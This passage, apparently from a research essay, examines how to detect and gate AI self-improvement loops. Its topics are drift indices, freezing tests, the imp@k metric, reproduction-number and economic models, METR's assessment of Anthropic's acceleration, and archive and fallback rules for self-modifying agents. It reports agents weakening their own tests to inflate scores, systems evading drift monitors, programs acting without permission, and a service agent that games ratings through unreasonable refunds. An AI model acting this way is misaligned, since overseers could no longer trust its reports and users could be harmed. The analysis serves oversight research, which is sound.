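- **Structural drift** is the average relative change in features such as length, number of lines and use of code blocks, with each feature capped at 1.
- **Distributional drift** is the Wasserstein distance between the embeddings of recent answers and those of the original ones, or roughly how far one set would have to move to match the other.

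The researchers chose the weights using examples that people had labelled for drift:

index = 0.38 × semantic + 0.12 × lexical + 0.21 × structural + 0.29 × distributional

The process stops if the index rises above 0.44, if the answers violate every constraint, if the estimated risk of losing earlier gains is too high, or if quality has barely changed for three cycles.

With these weights, an answer with an unrelated meaning adds 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.19 to the index through the semantic component, while a complete change of format can add 0.21. Distributional drift would usually rise along with semantic drift, so a change of meaning probably adds more in total. Even so, an agent that starts writing long bulleted answers could score worse than one that starts giving subtly wrong ones.

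Sahoo and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 189 tasks, with up to 20 cycles of improvement for each.

| Tasks (63 of each) | Quality before | Quality after | Average drift index | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |

Average drift stayed below the threshold in all three areas. Truthfulness improved least and drifted most, and 91 of the 170 violations in that area were fabrications. This pattern is plausible because it is much easier to check whether code runs than whether a fluent answer is true.

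The experiment had no comparison run without monitoring, so it is hard to tell whether SAHOO kept drift low or these tasks would have produced little drift anyway. The "improved model" in each cycle also comes from giving the model an improvement prompt, so the experiment seems closer to repeated revision of an answer than to a system that makes lasting changes to itself.

The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that converged (27.5% and 91.5%) and the size of the calibration set (6 and 18 tasks). It attributes 117 losses of earlier gains to a single task that alternated between two strategies, but a task has at most 20 cycles, so that total is impossible unless some cycles count more than once. SAHOO is more useful as a description of what an auditor could measure than as evidence that the measurements work.

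A more basic problem with using drift to detect loops is that any real improvement changes the answers. Tuesday's search script would probably cause some drift, but so would a new model from the supplier or a different mix of bugs to fix. A loop can also produce almost no measured drift, for instance if the agent weakens its tests but keeps writing the same kind of code. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that a bad baseline makes the index misleading, and that a system designed to evade the index might succeed.

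### Freezing the suspected part

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment. The auditor makes two copies of the pipeline and freezes the suspected part in one, so that later versions of that part never take effect. Both copies then run for the same number of rounds on the same tasks. If the part belongs to a working self-improvement loop, the frozen copy should improve more slowly than the other copy or stop improving.

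In the maintenance pipeline, one copy of the agent would keep Monday's `agent/tools/` while the other used whatever scripts the agent wrote. The auditor would score both on jobs that neither copy can see or edit. A single comparison on 40 jobs would be weak evidence. If each job had a 78% chance of success, an unchanged agent's score would typically vary by two or three jobs from run to run, about the size of Tuesday's improvement from 31 to 34.

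When the tests are frozen, the two copies need to be compared on the outside score. If the agent has been raising its internal score by weakening the tests, the frozen copy will merge fewer changes and appear to have stalled, even though its outside score might be equal to or higher than the other copy's. An auditor who looked only at the internal score would conclude that the frozen tests had blocked real progress.

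The ablations of the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents are freezing tests, although the researchers used them to explain gains, not to search for unknown loops. They show that freezing often removes only part of a gain, so the question for an auditor is how much disappears. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, kept more than half of its gain without self-improvement.

### A score for the ability to improve

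A better result on the task doesn't necessarily mean that an agent has become better at improving agents. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues introduce a measure called improvement@*k*, or imp@*k*, to separate the two. It starts with a meta agent *M* and a task agent *A*. *M* produces up to *k* new task agents from *A* and its descendants. The researchers pick the one with the best validation score, *A*\*, and compare it with the original on separate test tasks:

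imp@*k* = test score of *A*\* − test score of *A*

*M* stays frozen throughout. Otherwise, the result would mix its ability to improve task agents with its ability to improve itself along the way.

The researchers used the measure to test whether what hyperagents had learned about making improvements would help on an unfamiliar task. They took one hyperagent from each of five earlier runs on paper review and robot rewards and gave each one 50 attempts to produce a good grader of olympiad mathematics solutions. They also transferred the meta agent and the task agent separately.

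| What the researchers transferred | imp@50 (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Task agent only | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both parts | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

The transferred hyperagents also scored 0.0 on the mathematics task at first, so they had no initial advantage in grading. Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. Agents from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine, whose procedure for proposing edits stayed fixed, had an imp@50 of 0.0 on the same task. This is good evidence that the editable part had become better at producing improvements, which is the second of the four conditions.

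The size of the effect is less certain. The untrained grader scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. With four possible grades, random guesses in the right format would score roughly 0.25, so part of the 0.630 reflects learning the format. The researchers also chose which hyperagents to transfer by how much their descendants had improved, so the result describes successful improvers, not typical ones. The wide interval for the task agent alone means it may have helped in some runs.

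Freezing can produce false alarms if it damages the pipeline in some other way. For example, an old script might stop working with a new version of the product, and the frozen copy would then fall behind even if the agent's edits had never helped it make better edits. A gap can also appear by chance if there are too few runs, but repeating long runs takes a lot of compute. *The Log is the Agent* proposes splitting a recorded run just before a change and continuing it with and without that change. Both branches reuse the stored history, so the auditor only has to run what comes after the split. The paper leaves building a working self-improving system to future work.

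An auditor who freezes one part can also miss a loop that takes another route. An agent with frozen tools may put the same improvement in its prompt, and an engineer who sees the frozen copy doing badly may fix it by hand. If the copies share a memory file or a set of training examples, the frozen copy benefits from the other's work, and the difference between them shrinks. If a supplier trains its next model on logs from the unfrozen copy and gives both copies that model, they could improve equally. The auditor would then see no difference, even though the agent's work had helped produce the new model.

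## Telling whether a laboratory's development loop is compounding

A supplier that trains its next model on its customers' logs runs a much larger loop than the maintenance pipeline, and a freezing test would be hard to arrange for it. No one can run two copies of a whole AI laboratory for a year and give AI assistance to only one. The evidence about laboratories is therefore mostly indirect, such as benchmark scores, staff surveys and counts of merged code.

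These measures are easy to misread because there are three separate things to find out:

1. Does AI do part of the research?
2. Does that make the research faster?
3. Does each gain in capability produce a further gain of at least equal size?

A loop compounds only if the answer to the last question is yes. AI could write all of a laboratory's code without speeding up its research, for example if the researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. AI could also double the speed of research without the loop compounding, if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than AI's ability to find them. The laboratory could still pass the four-condition test in either case.

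### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives the question about compounding a precise form. He treats the whole laboratory as the system, including its people and computers, and defines a number that works much like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

*R* = (transmitted share × recursive gain) / hardness

Capability here means how few resources the system needs to complete a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard. The recursive gain is how much a small rise in capability would increase later research productivity if nothing were lost along the way. The transmitted share is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and integration and reaches the successor system. Hardness is how much productivity falls as progress uses up the easier improvements.

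Suppose that hardness is 1, the recursive gain is 1.5, and capability has just risen by 1%. Without losses, the rise in capability would increase research productivity by 1.5%, while harder problems would reduce it by 1%. With a transmitted share of 0.4, the increase is only 0.6%, so the laboratory ends up about 0.4% less productive than before. With a share of 0.8, the increase is 1.2%, so the laboratory ends up about 0.2% more productive.

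| Transmitted share | *R* | Lead at the start | After one cycle | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 (damped) | 10 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 (amplified) | 10 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 17.3 |

The lead in the table is how far a one-off breakthrough has put the laboratory ahead of where it would otherwise be. The figures apply when research is so fast that only the length of the development cycle limits the loop. In the damped case, the laboratory keeps improving with AI's help, but the lead from the breakthrough fades.

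The transmitted share is different from loop closure, which is about who validates a change. Burtsev points out that a laboratory with many human reviewers can have a high share if they evaluate and integrate AI-made work efficiently, while a highly autonomous system can have a low share if its work fails evaluation. But review can become a bottleneck as volume grows. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review is already the constraint inside Anthropic. A model that writes code faster then lengthens the review queue without necessarily contributing more to the next model.

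### Why speed is a poor guide

The development cycle is the time between an improvement in capability and its return as faster research. Burtsev shows that it limits how quickly a lead can grow, however fast the research itself becomes:

maximum growth rate = ln *R* / cycle length

When *R* is 1.2, a lead takes at least 3.8 cycles to double. That is 1.9 years with six-month cycles, the length Burtsev uses in his main simulations, and just under a year with three-month cycles. A laboratory can therefore amplify its lead faster by shortening its cycle, even if *R* stays the same.

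When research moves more slowly, compounding can be very hard to distinguish from ordinary progress. For example, if the same loop had a six-month cycle and harder problems alone would cut research productivity by about 63% a year, the lead would take around five and a half years to double.

A laboratory's benchmark scores can rise steeply whether its loop is compounding or damped. In Burtsev's basic model, more staff or more computing makes capability grow faster but leaves *R* unchanged, so a rich laboratory with an *R* of 0.6 can improve faster than a poor one with an *R* of 1.2. In one of his simulations, *R* stays below 1 throughout, but AI assistance still shortens the time to the point he labels artificial general intelligence from 24 years to about 21. In another, *R* rises modestly above 1 and falls back again well before that point, which arrives after about 13 years.

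*R* falls back in the simulation because hardness rises as a line of research nears exhaustion. A new architecture or training method could raise *R* again, so a laboratory might go through several periods of compounding.

Measuring one laboratory may also miss compounding that happens between laboratories. Suppose each of two laboratories has an *R* of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.4 from the other's published methods, shared tools and departing staff. Neither loop compounds alone, but the pair has an *R* of 1.1.

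Burtsev chose the values for gain, hardness and transmitted share in his simulations to produce different kinds of behaviour. He notes that nobody has estimated these values directly, so his dates are not forecasts.

### A first attempt at the numbers

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a closely related condition and try to put numbers into it. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" and ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI is enough to accelerate progress without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. This happens if:

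return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability > 1

Algorithmic efficiency rises as a laboratory needs less computing to train a model to a given level. The return to research compares growth in this efficiency with growth in research inputs. The researchers use estimates that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A 2.7-fold increase in efficiency adds about 6.5 ECI points, so the last factor is 6.5.

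The middle factor then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on this factor, so they estimate it roughly. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later reported working about four times as fast with AI. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold increase is about 9% per point. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop was probably not self-sustaining over this period. They do expect the effect per point to be rising.

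That conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. The 9% figure makes the whole product about 0.56, close to the damped case above. But the paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency across all stages of training grows tenfold each year. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7% per point and the product rises to about 1.2. On the other hand, the threshold is higher if total research inputs are growing faster than the calculation assumes, and OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists describe the calibration as "very loose" and say that they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

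The two models define compounding in mostly the same way. Burtsev adds the delay between cycles and separates out the gains that never reach a successor. Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into quantities a company could report. They also explain how a real acceleration could stop early. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any computing, the total would fall only by half. AI might make rapid progress on research that is easy to check and then stall on the rest.

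### What the usual measures can answer

| Measure | Does AI do part of the research? | Is research faster? | Is the loop compounding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-task benchmarks | Only whether it could | No | No |
| Share of code written by AI | Yes, for coding | No | No |
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI's "research intern" | Yes, for short tasks | No | No |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity | Indirectly | Weak evidence | No |
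| Anthropic's test for a twofold acceleration | No | Yes | No |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Indirect evidence |

Research-task benchmarks measure ability under test conditions. MLE-bench sets machine learning engineering tasks, RE-Bench sets open-ended research engineering problems, and PaperBench asks agents to replicate published research. Burtsev notes that such tests don't show how a more capable model affects the productivity of later AI development. Results in recent system cards, the documents that companies publish with new models, are mixed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but have low pass rates on complex debugging.

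A benchmark also stops being informative once models score near its maximum. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can rerun the analysis behind a published paper, the success rate was about 20% in 2024, and the benchmark was saturated fifteen months later. Anthropic says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and CSET finds the existing evidence, including benchmarks, insufficient for measuring or forecasting automated AI research.

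METR has tried to compare costs more directly using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster, and that METR estimated each further 1% took people about 16 hours, or $2,500. Six AI models then tried to improve an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 each, and made only small contributions. Repeating this measurement over time could help estimate the hardness of further improvement as well as the models' ability, because it would show whether each 1% was becoming more expensive. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to apple-picking robots, which may quickly clear all the low branches but still leave most of the remaining work to people.

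Code-share figures come from real work, but they measure volume. Fortune (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude writes more than 80% of its merged code and that engineers ship roughly eight times as much code as before 2025. A discussion started by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, includes an argument that limits what this can mean. If half of a researcher's time went on things other than coding, and every result still needed the same mix of coding and other work, even instant coding could only double output, including code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that the mix has changed, perhaps because engineers now test many more ideas in code. They may find good ideas about as often as before. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

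### Anthropic's index and OpenAI's research intern

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. The claim that Claude "leads" part of the company's research comes from this index and refers to work at AL4. The share of work at that level rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, more than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, the level where AI does large portions of a task under close human direction, and none was at AL5.

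IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

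The index is the best public evidence of how much of one laboratory's research AI does, but its rise may overstate the change in daily work. A task counts towards the 26% only if it reaches AL4, and most tasks were already at AL3 or above by August, so a modest improvement across many tasks close to AL4 could produce a large jump. A lenient grader could also produce one. To check the grading, people would have to rate a sample of the same tasks.

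The index is also hard to convert into speed. If the 26% of work that Claude leads had taken 26% of everyone's time, and Claude now did it instantly, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, if people spend the saved time checking its work.

OpenAI made a similar claim in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), announcing that it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

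A chart from OpenAI's report, reproduced by Willison, shows that the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. This increase is good evidence that researchers find the agents useful, but spending is an input to research and doesn't measure its output.

### How much faster Anthropic has become

Anthropic's system cards address speed more directly by testing whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The company's early evidence was weak. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic's report relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse questions. METR also said the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before fully automating it.

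By August, Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR later examined the public version of Anthropic's risk report and a private one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

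The strongest evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared on 5 November. METR had about eleven weeks of access to internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the main estimates:

- Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.
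- On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).
- About 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI, though METR calls this number very uncertain.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Researchers told METR that AI contributed mainly as an assistant, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

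"Twice as fast" can mean twice Anthropic's past pace, which is METR's comparison, or twice the pace Anthropic would have without AI assistance, which is the comparison in the August statement. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling from the past pace, the company would have reached about 1.2 times that pace anyway, so AI multiplied the pace by roughly 1.7. The earlier period probably also benefited somewhat from AI, which would make the full effect larger.

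The three published estimates increase, but they don't establish that the pace rose from one to the next, because all three are consistent with METR's confidence interval. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives Anthropic's earlier figures as at least 1.5 times in the Opus 5.5 system card and about 1.7 times in the Haiku 5.5 card. METR's figure of 1.9 times is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

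Staff gave much larger estimates in informal polls, where users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and one person's speed is not the same as the company's. The estimates also don't show that the company has reached the threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' formula, where roughly a tenfold increase in research effort over 16 ECI points would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The formula uses total research effort, including experiments that AI assistants can't speed up, and the newest model is probably more than 16 points ahead of the starting model.

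Readers can't fully assess the limits of METR's estimate because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to models. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that explaining the speedup would help others go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

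The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the overall improvement. METR adds that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster by comparison.

### Does a doubled pace mean compounding?

A doubled pace is exactly what a damped loop can produce while a company keeps growing. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, suppose that staff and computing grow at a steady rate and that the product in their condition is *p*, somewhere below 1. Each unit of progress from outside inputs then leads to a further *p* units, then *p*² and so on. Once the effect has settled, the equations imply:

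pace with feedback / pace without feedback = 1 + *p* + *p*² + … = 1 / (1 − *p*)

If *p* is 0.5, progress is twice as fast and stays that way. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times corresponds to values of *p* between about 0.2 and 0.7, if AI feedback explains all of the acceleration and the earlier period had none. This doesn't show that Anthropic's loop is damped, because a compounding loop would also pass through a doubled pace before speeding up further. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but the compute was still growing, so its results don't show what would happen if outside inputs stayed fixed.

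This supports much of Naam's sceptical reading. He also sees OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. METR's later findings fit his view that AI has mainly made human researchers more productive, since people still direct the work and AI mostly assists them. His distinction between faster research and a runaway loop holds even if the pace has doubled.

The sceptical case is weaker as a forecast. The unreleased models make it much harder to argue that the rate of progress has not changed apart from one jump, with Anthropic's Mythos model. As thezvi notes, someone who looked only at public models could argue that. The acceleration also surprised some well-informed people, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months,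 although it has little confidence in that finding and Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

According to thezvi, a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation assumes that the pace will keep rising, which a test for compounding would have to establish. Even if the pace is rising now, it may not keep rising, because *p* can increase without reaching 1. If *p* rose from 0.5 to 0.67, the pace would go from twice to three times its original level and then level off.

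Better data could reduce this uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents, and they suggest randomised trials to measure how much a more capable model adds to research productivity. A laboratory could, for instance, randomly assign some projects to its newest model and others to the previous one, then compare how many useful improvements from each group reach the next system. This would be a freezing test small enough for a laboratory to run. The laboratory would have to repeat it over several generations of models, because a single comparison measures the gain from one upgrade and can't show whether the next improvement has become harder to find.

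## What an automatic gate can and cannot guarantee

A company can decide what to do with tonight's changes without knowing whether its loop is compounding. If it leaves the decision to an automatic gate, it can be sure at most that the version now running has passed a particular set of tests. Many gates don't guarantee even that, because they decide only which changes pass. Which version runs and which version the agent edits next are separate decisions.

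In the invoicing company, a merged change to the agent automatically becomes both the version that runs and the starting point for the next edit. A system with an archive can decide separately which versions to keep, which to run and which to edit next, and each decision can go wrong. The best evidence of how comes from *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, in which Zhang and colleagues studied permission-checking programs. Testing only the program to be edited next did not reduce the number of unsafe programs running.

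### A shortcut that stopped being safe

Each history in these experiments begins with a correct program, the founder, which requests permission from the service before every protected action. A language model then edits the program to reduce the work it does when it runs. In one task, a full permission check takes 12 units of work, while checking whether the permission token has changed takes one. An obvious way to reduce the work is to store the answer and repeat the full check only when the token's version number changes. A program that does this passes all the initial tests.

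Then the service introduces delegated permission. Suppose a manager has authorised an agent to issue refunds, and the company withdraws the manager's authority. The agent's permission lapses too, but its token keeps the same version number. The optimised program therefore keeps issuing refunds, while the founder stops because it still checks permission every time.

The program relied on permission changing only when the token changed, which was true until the service changed. The initial tests were correct for the service as it worked before then, the editor's instructions required preserving the permission rules, and nobody attacked the program.

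After rule changes of this kind, the running program was unsafe in 22 of the 24 histories that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to miss permitted work instead, and Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct. In a separate experiment with unchanged rules, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs were correct in all 792 selections, while Qwen3 Coder produced nearly all the lasting failures. A model's good record under one set of rules was therefore a poor guide to how its programs would perform under new ones.

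### Old scores in the archive

Once the new tests were available, editing the running program usually fixed these failures quickly, but they lasted when the system chose programs from an archive based on their old scores.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in 48 histories, using components from the Darwin Gödel Machine and from OpenEvolve, an open-source evolution loop. The permission rules changed after the eighth edit. When the system used old scores, it kept the same unsafe programs through the hundredth edit in 22 histories, even though every affected archive contained a correct program. In one history, a program from the third edit scored zero on the current tests, but its stored score of 0.108 ranked it ahead of correct programs from the ninth and thirteenth edits.

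The remedy was to re-test everything in the archive, replace the old scores and then continue the search. In that history, the system switched to the program from the thirteenth edit before the editor wrote any new code. The table compares the two approaches after 60 edits. A program counts as fully correct only if it also completes all permitted work, so it can't succeed by refusing everything.

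| Scores used (48 histories each) | Unsafe, original tests | Fully correct, original tests | Unsafe, independent tests | Fully correct, independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 22 | 7 | 25 | 6 |
| Refreshed | 0 | 48 | 3 | 43 |

Re-testing works only if someone notices that the conditions have changed. In the experiment, the researchers announced the new rules and supplied tests for them, but a real service might change its permissions without telling its users. Zhang and colleagues suggest recording which rules each evaluation used, so that a change in the rules can trigger new tests. For robots, the change may be physical. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a replaced gripper, which can invalidate a behaviour the robot learned with the old one, and restoring earlier software doesn't bring that behaviour back.

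### When every proposal fails

Even up-to-date tests don't stop an unsafe program from running if the gate has no rule for what to do when nothing passes. Let *w*ₜ be the program that runs after round *t*, and let *P*ₜ be the programs that pass in that round, out of the incumbent, *w*ₜ₋₁, and two new proposals. The keep rule is then:

*w*ₜ = the best-ranked program in *P*ₜ, if at least one program passes

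*w*ₜ = *w*ₜ₋₁, if none passes

When there is no acceptable replacement, the second line keeps the existing program. This is less cautious than it seems, because that program has just failed the tests too.

To isolate this effect, Zhang and colleagues tested two rules on the same failed incumbents, proposals and test results. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each tried to repair 42 failed programs, and all three candidates failed in 14 of the 84 attempts. In all 14, the keep rule left an unsafe program running, while the fallback rule ended the unsafe behaviour by restoring the founder.

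The failures can also last a long time. In 198 histories with unchanged rules, the gate eventually began to run its full set of tests. From then on, the keep rule selected an unsafe program 346 times, each time the same code that had been running in the previous round. These cases come from only nine starting programs, and all but one involved Qwen3 Coder, so they aren't a good estimate of how often this would happen elsewhere. Better detection alone would not have helped in these cases, because the gate had already detected every failure.

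A fallback version also needs to be tested against the current rules. When the permission rules changed, Zhang and colleagues found, for each of the 72 histories, the latest program that had passed all the old tests. Twenty of these programs were unsafe under the new rules and another 15 failed in other ways, so rolling back to the last approved version would have restored a faulty program almost half the time. The founders all still worked, but only because they did not use the shortcut.

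Sometimes there is no good version to restore. In another 24 histories, a new requirement for receipts made every stored program fail, including the founder, so the only option left was to pause until the editor produced a program that passed. That took one round in 23 histories and two in the other. Compared with the keep rule, pausing prevented only one round of unsafe execution, and both rules ended with 24 correct programs. Pausing would prevent more unsafe execution if repairs took longer, but it would also stop permitted work for longer. A company can easily pause a maintenance agent for a night, but it can't easily pause the system that takes its customers' payments.

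### Where the next repair starts

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the starting point of an edit matters by trying to repair 42 programs that had become unsafe in earlier runs. They started either from the failed program or again from the founder, with the same tests, feedback and keep rule. After six rounds with the original editors (Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder), 14 programs were still unsafe when the repair started from the failed program, compared with only one when it started from the founder.

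GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired nearly all the programs from either starting point. But unsafe or otherwise faulty versions still ran during the repairs, as the table shows.

| Correct versions selected to run, out of 252 | Original editors | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the failed program, keep rule | 140 | 245 | 239 |
| Edit the founder, keep rule | 212 | 243 | 249 |
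| Edit the failed program, run the founder if nothing passes | 252 | 252 | 252 |

A better editor can therefore end a failure sooner, while a fallback protects users until the repair is ready. For the two stronger models, most of this difference is not visible in the final programs alone.

These protections reduced the savings. In 288 histories without a change of rules, ordinary editing for efficiency cut running costs by an average of 60.9%, but only 193 of the final programs were fully correct. Testing every change in full from the start cut costs by 43.4%, and all 288 programs were correct. These savings exclude the cost of testing, which exceeds them if each version handles only one batch of work. With 100 batches per version, the total cost including tests was about 63% of the founder's.

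### Failures that the tests missed

The 48 programs with refreshed scores all passed the original tests, but three still behaved unsafely on independently written tests that combined events in new ways, such as changing several permissions between requests. In the longer runs of 100 edits, choosing by current test results still left six of 48 programs unsafe on the independent tests.

One of the three programs stored a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. Suppose it has stored permission for requests A and B, and then both permissions lapse. When A comes in again, the program detects the new version number, checks A and updates the stored number. B's old decision now appears current, so the program acts on B without permission. Testing A and B separately would not reveal the fault.

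The experiments also make a gate's job easier. They start with a correct founder and assume that the rules and tests are right. The same language models write all the edits, and the evolving programs only check permissions, so these histories do not meet the four-condition test for a self-improvement loop. A system that got better at editing might also get better at finding gaps in its tests. However, the problem may be less common elsewhere. When Zhang and colleagues evolved the workflows of airline and retail service agents, they found no increase in unauthorised actions.

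*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write their own changes. After a failure, an agent proposes a rule for its future behaviour, and a gate outside the agent's control replays past cases with the new rule applied. The gate keeps the rule if it improves the failed case without making any replayed case noticeably worse. Of 383 rules that the gate rejected after these replays, 211 had improved the failed case but damaged something that used to work. A gate that checked only whether the failed case improved would have accepted all 211.

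The gate checked at most two previously successful cases per round, so it probably missed other damage. It also had trouble detecting rules that caused harm only in combination. In one of five configurations with detailed records, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna started slightly ahead of an unmodified agent and ended slightly behind it, while the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. Each rule had passed the gate. A further check tested the whole rule set for drops of at least 0.05 on stored cases, but this decline was smaller and spread over many tasks. Tayebati and colleagues did not run the same agents without a gate, so the study doesn't measure how much the gate helped overall.

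Statistics can make a gate's guarantee more precise. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), the gate tests proposed changes on a sample of users' tasks and adopts a change only if the statistical bounds on its effects meet set limits. The guarantee depends on the theory's assumptions and on the true effects falling within those bounds. A sample of past tasks would also provide little evidence about a kind of permission that didn't exist when users sent those tasks.

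### Safety can decline without an attacker

A gate can also miss a serious decline in safety because none of its tests measures it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines such declines, which it calls "misevolution", in systems that improve their models, memory, tools or workflows. In the experiments on memory and workflows described here, nobody tampered with the improvement process, and harmful requests appeared only in the safety tests before and after it.

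In the memory experiment, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. The agent was then asked to write harmful code. It refused 99.4% of requests without the strategies in its prompt and 54.4% with them, and the success rate of the harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Some of the drop in refusals may come from the extra text in the prompt rather than from what the agent had learned, because the comparison was with an agent that had no memory.

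The workflow experiment used AFlow, a program that searches for better ways to organise calls to a language model. AFlow spent 20 rounds improving a workflow on ordinary programming problems. The resulting workflow made three attempts at each problem and combined them into a final answer. Although this design looked harmless, refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the success rate of those requests rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The combining step tended to favour more detailed answers, which for a harmful request could mean more dangerous ones.

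Shao and colleagues also tested agents built on eight models on 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and encouraged the agent to make a tool, which it could then reuse in the riskier second task. On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. Without a before-and-after comparison, this shows that reusing tools is risky but not that the agents became less safe. Another experiment tested whether agents would adopt outside tools, but the code contained planted malware, so the result isn't evidence that safety declines without an attacker.

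Safety can decline gradually, as it did in models that trained on their own data, or suddenly. A simulated customer-service agent stayed stable for 50 rounds, then became much less safe by round 60. Between those rounds, it gave an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. Occasional audits could easily miss the moment this happened. The invoicing company would have a similar problem with its agent's ungated nightly notes.

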